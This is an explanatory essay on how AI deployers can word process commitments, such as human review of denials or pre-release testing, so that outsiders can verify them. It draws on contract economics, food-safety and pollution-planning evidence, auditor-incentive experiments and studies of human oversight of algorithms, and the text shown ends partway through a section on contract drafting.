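# Writing enforceable process commitments for AI deployers that outsiders can verify

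## What is a process commitment, and what would it take to enforce one?

A process commitment is a promise to follow stated steps. A bank that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to screen loan applications might promise that an employee will read every rejection. A company that builds chatbots might promise that an outside team will test each new model before customers can use it. If they promised instead that the rejections would be fair or the model harmless, they would be making outcome commitments, which promise a result regardless of the steps taken to reach it.

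Both kinds of promise matter to outsiders, meaning anyone outside the organisation who wants to know whether it kept its word, such as a customer, a person affected by the system, a regulator, an auditor, a journalist or a court. Process commitments are hard to enforce mainly because outsiders seldom see the steps happen.

### Deployers and developers

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system or offers it to others, whether or not it built the system. The developer is the organisation that built it. A hospital that licenses an AI diagnostic tool from another company is a deployer but not a developer.

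The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a deployer a little differently, as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. Its nearest term for a developer is "provider", meaning someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A firm that only sells a system to others is therefore not a deployer under the Act. The wider meaning, which includes such firms, is more useful for studying promises, because a firm that sells access to a model makes public promises about it much as a firm that uses one does.

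One organisation can hold both roles. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a questionnaire for working out which of the Act's duties apply, is meant to be completed once for each role an organisation holds. Large AI companies usually hold both. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, train their models and also run the chatbots through which most people use them.

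The distinction affects what an organisation can sensibly promise. An insurer that buys software controls who checks its recommendations but may know little about how the vendor tested it. A company that both builds and runs a model should know how the model was tested. In either case, the people at risk may have no part in the arrangement. The AI Act's preamble notes that use of a system may affect people other than the deployer (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 13*).

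### One promise in three forms

Suppose a health insurer uses software to recommend which claims to refuse, and wants to reassure patients who fear wrongful denials. It could word its promise in any of these ways.

| Form | What the insurer promises | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Process commitment | "A physician reviews each denial before it takes effect." | A single denial that no physician reviewed |
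| Outcome commitment | "Fewer than 1% of denials are wrong." | An error rate of 1% or more, however careful the review |
| Conditional commitment | "If a test shows that new software wrongly recommends denial in more than 1% of sample claims, we correct and retest it before release." | A release after a failed test, with no correction or no retest |

American patients have sued insurers over promises much like the first. The conditional form is more familiar from the companies that build the most capable models. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, calls these "if-then commitments" and gives an example. If a model's guidance could give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the company may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that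 guidance. The company must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it should not deploy or keep the model.

People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on the promise, since it requires little beyond testing until the condition is met. But the promise then depends heavily on the test. The Carnegie primer warns that a model can seem incapable under one set of prompts and prove capable under another, so testers have to work hard to draw out its best performance, and the promise should take effect somewhat before the danger point. The "then" half can be either a step, such as "correct and retest", or a result, such as "a determined user would reliably fail", and an outsider would need different evidence for each. AI Lab Watch, which keeps a public list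 of AI companies' commitments, suggests another type of condition for measures that are burdensome and ineffective for one company alone, under which each company promises to act if it gets assurance that its rivals will too.

A deployer can keep its process and still cause harm, or break it without harming anyone. Suppose the insurer issues 10,000 denials in a year, and for each one a physician opens the file, reads the software's recommendation and agrees with it. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, 500 patients lose cover that their policies gave them, even though a physician reviewed every case. Now suppose the physicians are careful, but nobody is on duty for one week and 200 denials go out unread. If all 200 are correct, the insurer has broken its promise 200 times but harmed nobody.

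Economists have a compact way of putting this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016), written for the Nobel prize that went to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, sets out a model in which one party acts and another receives the benefit:

π = b(a) + ε

Here *a* is the action, *b(a)* is its average benefit, and *ε* is noise with an average of zero. For the insurer, *a* would be the care that goes into each review, π the accuracy of the denials, and *ε* everything else that affects accuracy, such as an odd mix of claims or missing hospital records. More care improves accuracy on average, but in any one year a careless insurer can get good results or a careful one bad results. An outcome commitment holds the insurer responsible for both *a* and *ε*. A process commitment covers only *a*, which seems fairer, but it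 is useful only if somebody can find out what *a* was.

The two kinds of evidence can support each other. Holmström proved in 1979 that a contract should use an additional signal exactly when it carries information about the action that the outcome does not. His theorem concerns payment, but the same logic applies here. A log of what the physicians did is worth having alongside the error rate, provided that it contains information about their care that the error rate does not.

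The outcome commitment is also harder to check than its single number makes it seem, because someone has to judge whether each of many denials was wrong. An auditor who rechecked 300 randomly chosen denials and found no mistakes could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no mistakes in a sample that size only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If she found even one mistake, she would need a larger sample to be as confident. A patient could prove a breach of the process commitment with just her own case, by showing that no physician opened her file.

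### Where AI commitments come from

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary pledges at the White House. The fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mostly lists actions for the companies to take, such as testing systems for security before release (partly with independent experts), protecting unreleased model weights, and helping third parties find and report vulnerabilities. It does not set a numerical limit on acceptable harm.

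That September, AI companies began to publish safety frameworks, documents in which they say how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, on terms that mix all three forms of promise. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and describe the processes it would follow if a model reached one. "In the extreme" it would not develop or deploy the model at all. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR. Nine frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

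Since 2025, some of these promises have been backed by law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on the most capable models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's approach has companies design the safety practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. As of September 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive federal framework (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

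The White House has kept to voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord there. It contains voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), mainly internal controls and independent audits. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitments as "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". By contrast, recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which are not yet law, would have the state set baseline standards in place of the companies and make outside oversight mandatory.

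### Clear, binding, provable, punishable

People who ask whether a commitment is enforceable may be asking whether it is clear, whether it is binding, whether anyone can prove a breach, or whether a breach leads to a sanction. A commitment can meet some of these conditions and not others.

A promise is clear if a reader can tell in advance what would break it. The 2023 White House pledge to test systems before release is at least partly clear. A company that released a model with no testing would have broken it, though the fact sheet leaves open how much testing is enough. The pledge in the same document to prioritise research on societal risks is much less clear, because it is hard to name any conduct that would plainly violate it. Safety frameworks vary in the same way. In the excerpts that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects, Meta wrote that it "will stop development"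 of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". A law that requires a company to comply with its own framework adds little where the framework only describes what the company "may" do.

A promise binds a deployer only if the deployer isn't free to drop it. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a company can withdraw from a voluntary pledge whenever it likes with little immediate consequence. His example is Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed that commitment in early 2025. Some statements were never commitments, and AI Lab Watch asks companies to distinguish between explaining a plan and committing to it.

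A voluntary commitment can still be enforceable, for example if the deployer writes it into a contract. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren’t just voluntary* argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can enforce the 2023 pledges as claims made to the public, judging them by the overall impression they leave on an ordinary consumer. Wildeford adds that courts in negligence cases often look at what similar companies do, so a widely shared pledge may help define reasonable care even for a firm that never made it.

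Proof is a separate problem. Contract theorists call a fact observable if the parties know it, and verifiable if someone could prove it to a court or another third party at a cost worth bearing. Suppose a supervisor at the insurer sits beside a physician and sees her approve forty denials without reading any of the records. The supervisor has observed the failure, but a court would have only forty entries with the physician's name and the time on them, and one employee's word against another's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists three obstacles: the other party may be unable to see the action, the action may be hard to describe in advance, and even when neither is a problem, a court may be unable to establish what happened. Most outsiders can observe less than the supervisor can. The patient, for example, cannot see into the office at all.

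The last element is a sanction, which may be damages, a lost contract, a fine or only bad publicity, which works if people are paying attention. *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, by the law firm Steptoe, puts fines under SB 53 at up to $1 million per violation. A company could clearly promise to test every model for thirty days, skip the test and publicly admit it on its blog, yet face no consequences if nothing bound it to the promise. A hospital might instead have a signed contract under which its software supplier owes damages for any failure of "careful human review", but the hospital might never be able to show that a review was careless.

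Anyone who drafts or relies on a process commitment therefore has to work out when a declared process reduces harm, and what wording and evidence would let an outsider prove that the deployer did not follow it.

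## Do promises about process reduce harm better than promises about outcomes?

Whether promises about process reduce harm better than promises about outcomes depends mainly on how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can count it. An insurer issues thousands of denials a year and an auditor can recheck a sample, so outsiders can test a promise about the error rate. A company whose system might cause a disaster once in fifty years will usually have a clean record whether or not it is careful, so outsiders learn far more from whether it followed its safety steps. Studies of food plants and factories suggest that required planning can reduce harm, though the effect depends heavily on who checks the work and who pays the checker.

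### The case for outcomes

An outcome commitment concerns what people want, which for a patient is the right decision on her claim. It also leaves the deployer free to choose its method. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that where a government can measure results, rules about results will generally cost less than rules that require a particular technology, because firms can pick the cheapest method or invent a better one. By contrast, an insurer that has promised to have a physician read every denial must keep paying for this even if a second program turns out to catch more mistakes.

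Process commitments also invite box-ticking. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) offers a model that helps to explain why. A worker has several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. If her pay depends heavily on the measured tasks, she moves her effort there and neglects the rest. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores may drill pupils for the test and stop teaching what it leaves out. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even when it can measure part of the work well. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes this as part of a move away from models "narrowly focused on pay for performance".

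A physician reviewing denials must open the file, think about the case and sign, but the computer records only the opening and signing. If the insurer pays a penalty only for unsigned files, it can save money by employing fewer physicians and having each of them sign faster. Every file can then be signed even as physicians review the cases less carefully.

The same objection applies to a badly chosen outcome. Suppose an insurer promises that fewer than 1% of its denials will be wrong, but finds 20 mistakes in 1,000 denials, a rate of 2%. It could correct the mistakes. It could also correctly deny another 1,100 obvious duplicate claims, which would bring the rate down to 20 in 2,100, or just under 1%, while leaving the same 20 patients without cover. It might also leave difficult claims pending for months, since an undecided claim cannot be a wrongful denial. Outcome commitments avoid box-ticking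 only to the extent that the measured outcome covers what matters.

### The case for process

Some harms are too delayed, too rare or too hard to trace for an outcome commitment to have much force. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares making firms pay for the harm they do with making them take precautions beforehand. He names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

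A company that uses AI could plausibly escape liability for the harm it causes. A job applicant rejected by a program may not know that a program was involved, and even if she does, she can seldom show that a careful employer would have hired her. By the time a pattern emerges, the company may have replaced the system or gone out of business.

A deployer's ability to pay matters most when the harm is severe. Suppose a deployer has assets of $50 million and runs a system that could do $1 billion of damage. A review process would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the damage from 2% to 1%. That would spare the public an average of $10 million a year, five times what the process costs. But the deployer can lose no more than its $50 million. If it must pay for any damage it causes, however careful it was, the process saves it an average of only $500,000 a year (1% of $50 million),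 so the deployer has no financial reason to adopt the process.

If the deployer instead owes damages only when it skipped the process, it has a stronger incentive to follow it, because doing so frees it from all liability. Skipping the process then costs 2% of $50 million, or $1 million a year, which is still less than the $2 million it would save.

A penalty for skipping the process itself can close the gap. Suppose the deployer owes $30 million whenever an inspector finds that it skipped the reviews, whether or not anyone was harmed, and an inspector has a 10% chance of finding out in any year. Skipping the reviews then costs an average of $3 million a year, which is more than doing them would cost. The deployer can afford the penalty, and nobody has to wait for a disaster to collect it. Compulsory insurance might also help. A firm with little to lose has less reason to buy full cover voluntarily,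 because part of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

A government that sets process rules may not know which precautions work. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell assumes that regulators know too little about the risk and that firms may escape paying for the harm. Under those assumptions, either liability or regulation can be better, and using both is generally better than using one. A deployer that writes its own process commitment draws on its own knowledge, which reduces the regulator's problem, but it can also commit to whatever is cheapest.

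Coglianese and Lazer use these trade-offs to judge which kind of rule is workable, based on how costly it is for government to measure results and how much firms differ from each other and change over time.

| | Results cheap to measure | Results costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms similar and stable | Rules about results or fixed steps | Fixed steps |
| Firms varied or changing | Rules about results | Rules about planning and management |

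Management-based regulation requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and, in some versions, follow it. A promise that a physician will read each denial commits a company to a fixed step. An AI company's safety framework is closer to a management plan, because the company decides which risks to test for and what to do about them. Both are process commitments, but a fixed step is easier to check, while a plan can adapt to a system that the company understands better than anyone else does.

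### Five clean years or thirty complete files

A small calculation shows how much more a process record can reveal when harm is rare. Suppose a careful deployer has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. An outsider does not know which kind she is dealing with. She learns that the deployer has gone five years without an incident. A careful deployer manages this with probability 0.99⁵ and a careless one with probability 0.98⁵, so the evidence favours "careful" by a factor of

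(0.99 / 0.98)⁵ ≈ 1.05

If she began by thinking the two equally likely, the clean record should only slightly raise the chance she gives to the deployer being careful, to about 51%.

Now suppose the deployer promised to keep a record of every safety review. The careful deployer lacks 1% of the required records and the careless one lacks 20%. The outsider picks thirty reviews at random, asks for the files, and finds all thirty complete. This favours "careful" by a factor of

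(0.99 / 0.80)³⁰ ≈ 600

Her estimate rises from 50% to about 99.8%. She would need about 630 years without an incident to learn as much from outcomes.

Frequent harms are different because an auditor can measure them directly. Suppose that 1% of a careful insurer's claim denials are wrong, compared with 2% of a careless insurer's. If an auditor rechecks 1,000 denials and finds ten mistakes, that result is about 23 times as likely with the careful insurer as with the careless one.

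The factor of 600 depends on two assumptions. One is that the records are true. If there is a 10% chance that a careless deployer would forge any missing records before the outsider arrived, it would produce thirty complete files about 10% of the time, and the factor would drop from 600 to about 7. Even a 1% chance would reduce it to about 66. Asking for more files would not help, because a forger can complete sixty as well as thirty. Once the sample is reasonably large, an outsider gains more from making the records hard to fake than from reading more of them.

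The other assumption is that the process reduces harm. Verifying that a deployer does its reviews doesn't tell an outsider whether the reviews work. Only outcome data can test that, and no single deployer has enough of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between annual incident rates of 1% and 2% at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 2,300 deployer-years of data from deployers that do the reviews and as many from deployers that don't. An industry might gather that much by pooling its incident data.

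The theory behind this comparison is the theorem on additional signals in *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979). The paper's example is a repairman who maintains a machine, which may break because he was careless or because a part outside his control failed. If his employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more when the fault was not his. He is blamed less for bad luck, and the employer can get the same effort for less money. A deployer and its software vendor could divide responsibility for an incident in the same way if their records showed whose part had failed.

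The paper also shows that an employer can save money by checking only after a bad result, or at random, and still get information worth having. If the check is very precise and the penalty can be high, even a small chance of a check may be enough to secure the right behaviour. But the theorem establishes only that the information has some value before subtracting the cost of collecting it, and Holmström notes that this value may occasionally be negligible. His model also assumes that the worker can affect the signal only through his work, whereas real firms can sometimes forge it.

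### What happened when governments required planning

Food safety has a long-running example of a process rule. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, each plant lists what could contaminate its food at every stage and finds the points where it can control the danger. It sets a limit at each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records. Under the older method, inspectors looked at and smelled carcasses, so they could not detect microbes. Laboratory tests could detect them, but perishable meat sometimes had to ship before the results came back.

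After the change, the USDA found that Salmonella contamination had fallen by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These before-and-after comparisons had no control group, so other changes may account for some of the improvement.

Compliance was still poor. When the USDA examined 47 plants closely in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them, and 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. We cannot tell from Coglianese and Lazer's figures whether an imperfectly followed process did some good or something else caused the decline. The USDA also tests for E. coli and Salmonella against set limits, so the plants were subject to rules about outcomes as well.

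USDA inspectors were present at every meat plant, but many could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials at two of the largest regional offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of those visits the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could check only paperwork.

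Coglianese and Lazer point to another weakness in letting firms write their own plans, which is done mainly because firms know about hazards an inspector would miss. A firm can leave out those same hazards with the least risk of being caught, and it has more reason to do so when they would be expensive to fix. An AI company could likewise leave out a dangerous ability that it knows about but that its standard tests do not reveal.

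Pollution planning provides better comparisons. A 1989 Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study that use and write a plan to reduce it. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm does not have to carry it out or show it to the public. The state reported that between 1990 and 1999 firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% and their toxic emissions by 87%. But other New England states without such laws also did better than the national average, so it is hard to credit the law with the whole decline.

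Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, looked beyond Massachusetts to all 14 states that adopted planning laws of this sort in the 1990s. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those under the laws cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. A working paper from Brandeis University, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimated that state pollution prevention programmes cut releases by 11% to 15%.

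These studies are the best evidence that a process rule can change results even when it does not require any particular result. Their main weakness is that plants reported their own releases and did not have to report a chemical if they used less than a threshold amount, so some of the apparent decline may come from the reporting rules. Another Brandeis paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found that when programmes made it easier for regulators to monitor pollution, reported releases could go up or down, depending on whether the regulators could verify the figures. A rise in reported harm may therefore mean that firms are reporting more honestly.

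Requiring a firm to write a plan may reduce harm even if the firm doesn't have to follow it. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that a firm forced to look for savings sometimes finds them, and wasted chemicals cost money. An insurer has no such incentive to find its wrongful denials, because each one saves it the price of a treatment. A planning duty by itself is therefore likely to work best where the harm also costs the firm money. With the insurer, an outsider would want proof that it had carried out its plan.

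### Promises that nobody checked

American chemical manufacturers also adopted a process commitment, called Responsible Care, after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), members of the trade association had to assess their accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the dangers. The programme did not set a safety level for plants to reach or require particular equipment.

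*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for plant size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no independent verification and no real penalty for ignoring its codes. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme can attract firms that want the reputation without the work. Membership was not random, but a programme that worked well should have produced a better result.

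Later research found mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, they found that members had fewer industrial accidents. The programme concentrated on preventing another accident like Bhopal, so members may have put their effort there and neglected routine emissions, roughly as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. In 2003 the association began to require outside certification.

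Formal management systems have a better record overall. Coglianese and Nash summarise research on plants that adopted one, which usually means a written policy, assigned responsibilities, training and regular audits. British plants with such systems kept better records and trained their workers better than similar plants, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Most of the other studies they cite found an association between these systems and lower pollution. It is hard to know how much of the reduction the systems caused, because firms that adopt one have often already decided to improve. One wood-products company adopted its system after the government had sued it over unlawful emissions, so any improvement may have been due more to the lawsuit than to the system.

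The closest test involving AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. It forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no maximum for bias, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

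In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer has to publish these documents only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer itself decides whether it does. An outsider who finds nothing on a website cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

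The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Neither the students' search nor the state audit measured whether the law made hiring fairer, but they show that outsiders may learn little from a disclosure rule when the firm decides whether it applies and the enforcer seldom checks.

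### Who pays the auditor

Independent auditors can have reasons to overlook problems. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private certifiers probably have an incentive to please the firms that hire them. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this concern.

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings proved accurate earned more.

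Under the ordinary system, auditors often invented readings just under the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Pollution from the plants also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the worst polluters.

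This is the strongest evidence on the first assumption behind the factor of 600. Plants under the ordinary system had complete but false files. Because the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checks together, nobody can tell which mattered most. The experiment also had an unusual advantage, since a technician could go back to the same chimney and measure it again. There is no comparable way to go back and measure how much attention a reviewer gave a file last March.

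More inspections alone achieved less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same group, reports an experiment with the same regulator that doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Those plants complied only slightly more. The researchers think the extra visits were poorly targeted, because the regulator's staff were better at finding the most extreme polluters when they chose which plants to inspect. A deployer's outside checker might therefore want to make some visits at random, so that nobody can prepare, and others where there is reason for suspicion.

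### Does human review improve decisions?

Many AI deployers promise that a person will review what the system recommends. Whether this reduces error depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how many she adds. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

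e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its mistakes. If she also makes 3% of the correct answers wrong, the final error rate is 2.5% plus 2.85%, or 5.35%, slightly worse than with no review. The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. To break even, she must be 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one when the software's error rate is 5%, and 99 times as likely when it is 1%.

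*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, as review usually does. Where people alone did better than the system alone, adding the system tended to help. A deployer that reports only that its reviewed decisions are better than unaided human ones leaves out the comparison with the software alone.

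Human reviewers also tend to accept an AI system's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports a German experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. All of these assessments, including the wrong ones, would have satisfied a promise that a qualified physician will look at each case.

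Reviewers who do disagree with the software may be wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who saw a risk score when deciding which defendants to release before trial, and who could depart from its recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The rest did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

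Useful review may depend on the reviewer having information beyond what the software provides. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had spoken to the caller and could look at other records, so they had some basis for doubting a score. An insurance physician who sees only a summary and a recommendation has no such basis.

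*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Deployers could apply the same test to their own promises, for example by mixing cases with known errors into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

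The insurer's position is better than the formula suggests if physicians review only denials. A physician who can overturn the software's denials but not its approvals will never add a wrongful denial. Her mistakes will lead the insurer to pay some claims it did not owe, but they will not take cover away from a patient. This kind of review may do little if she agrees with every denial, but it can make patients worse off only if people elsewhere in the process become careless because they expect her to catch their errors.

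### What carries over to AI

The case for promising only a process is fairly weak when AI systems make decisions in large numbers, such as refusing claims or screening job applicants, because someone can recheck a sample and count the errors. The research on human review suggests that a deployer should be required to do this check, since the promised step may have no effect. The process commitment is still useful to an individual patient, who knows only about her own case.

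The developers of the most capable models belong in the bottom right corner of Coglianese and Lazer's table, where rules about planning and management make most sense. Their products differ, change every few months, and might cause harms that have not yet happened. Responsible Care is the nearest precedent for the AI industry's safety frameworks, since firms wrote both sets of promises for themselves under the threat of regulation. Its history suggests that such promises work poorly when no outsider verifies them.

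Nobody has good evidence, though, that the processes in those frameworks prevent catastrophes. The food industry knew which bacteria it was trying to kill and could test the meat. AI companies can test for dangerous abilities, but those tests don't measure whether a process reduces disasters. All rules against rare catastrophes have this problem. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* of safety rules for industries such as offshore oil and pipelines found a lack of systematic research into which kinds of rule work, and under what conditions. It suggested that regulators and industry collect data on near misses and other warning signs. These may be too loosely connected to major accidents to serve as legal limits, but they could show whether a process is having any effect.

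Two features of AI make the older evidence harder to apply. First, thousands of deployers may use the same model, so one flaw can affect all of them at once, whereas a careless meat plant mostly contaminates its own meat. Clean records from a hundred deployers may therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence about the model they share. Second, AI systems change quickly. Inspectors could spend years learning the weaknesses of the same production line, but a developer may replace a model before anyone has gathered enough incidents to judge the process used to approve it.

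Meat inspection offers a workable combination, in which the plant follows its own plan and the USDA tests the meat for bacteria. An insurer could likewise promise that a physician will review every denial, and could have an outside auditor recheck a random sample each quarter. If the files were complete but the error rate stayed high, the insurer would have kept its promise and would know it needed a better process.

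## What makes a promise provable in court?

It is hard to prove that a physician kept a promise to review each denial carefully, because no record directly shows how carefully she thought. Businesses routinely put promises like this in their contracts, though economists long expected them not to. Businesses' reasons for including them help explain when an outsider can rely on such a promise.

### What a court cannot see

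Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, argue that contracts have gaps partly because the parties may be unable to describe events well enough for a court to verify later which ones happened. In a 1985 working version, they imagine a buyer and a seller who both learn, before they trade, what an item is worth to the buyer and what it will cost the seller. A court will know neither figure and can establish only whether they traded, how much the buyer paid and which written messages they exchanged. Without messages, the contract can set only one price for trading and one for not trading. A clause that tied the price to the seller's costs would be useless, even though both parties know those costs.

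In the model, nobody can forge a letter, but a recipient can hide one and deny that it ever came. The best available contract is quite different if a trustworthy third party, such as a telegraph company, keeps a copy of every message. A deployer that holds the only copy of its review log can hide it, just as the recipient can hide a letter.

*The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms* (Triantis, 2002) quotes Hart's example of the problem, a book he wrote for Oxford University Press. Anyone could read the book and judge its quality, but neither Hart nor the publisher could easily have proved in court that it met an agreed standard. His royalties therefore depended on sales. Sales were a proxy, meaning a provable fact that stands in for the thing that matters.

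On this reasoning, a deployer should promise something countable rather than "meaningful human review". Whether a review was meaningful is as hard to prove as the quality of a book, and outsiders cannot examine the review as they could read a book.

Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Limits of Contract Law*, also favour clear text, but for a different reason. They argue that most firms want a court to interpret a contract mainly from the document itself, because extra evidence costs money to present and contest. A firm can tolerate an occasional misreading if courts err equally in both directions, so it should spend money on drafting only until courts will get the meaning right on average. Schwartz and Scott make an exception for a contract on which the firm's survival depends. A patient who needs an expensive treatment is closer to that exception, since she has only one case and gains nothing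 from errors that favour somebody else.

Actual contracts do not fit the economists' prediction well. In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, Scott and Triantis (2006) searched a database of about 25,000 contracts and found that 53% used the word "reasonable" and 17% promised "best efforts".

### Who picks the proxy, and when

Scott and Triantis think economists have misdescribed what courts do. Each side brings the evidence that helps it, and in a civil case the court decides which version is more likely. The court does not investigate the facts itself. Even if a contract specifies the exact width of a part, the judge listens to experts who say they measured it.

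They compare two promises about a widget. If the seller promised a ten-pound widget, the seller's employee may testify to its weight just before delivery and the buyer's employee to its weight a day later. The court then only has to decide whom to believe. If the seller promised a widget of "merchantable" quality, the court must first decide what counts as evidence of quality. Weight and colour might both matter, and the two sides will disagree about which matters more.

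Unless the parties choose a proxy in advance by writing a precise term, a court will have to choose one later. They can be more precise than the ten-pound promise by making payment depend on a particular piece of evidence, such as a signed document. An insurer could likewise promise that every file will contain a signed review form, that a physician will open the patient's records, or that the review will be meaningful. The signed form is the easiest of these to prove, but also the easiest to produce without helping the patient.

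### Paying now or paying later

Drafting precise terms costs money because the parties must imagine what could happen, agree on what each should do and write it down. If they leave the terms vague, they spend more in court arguing about what the words require. They face that later cost only if there is a dispute, and they may avoid most of it by settling.

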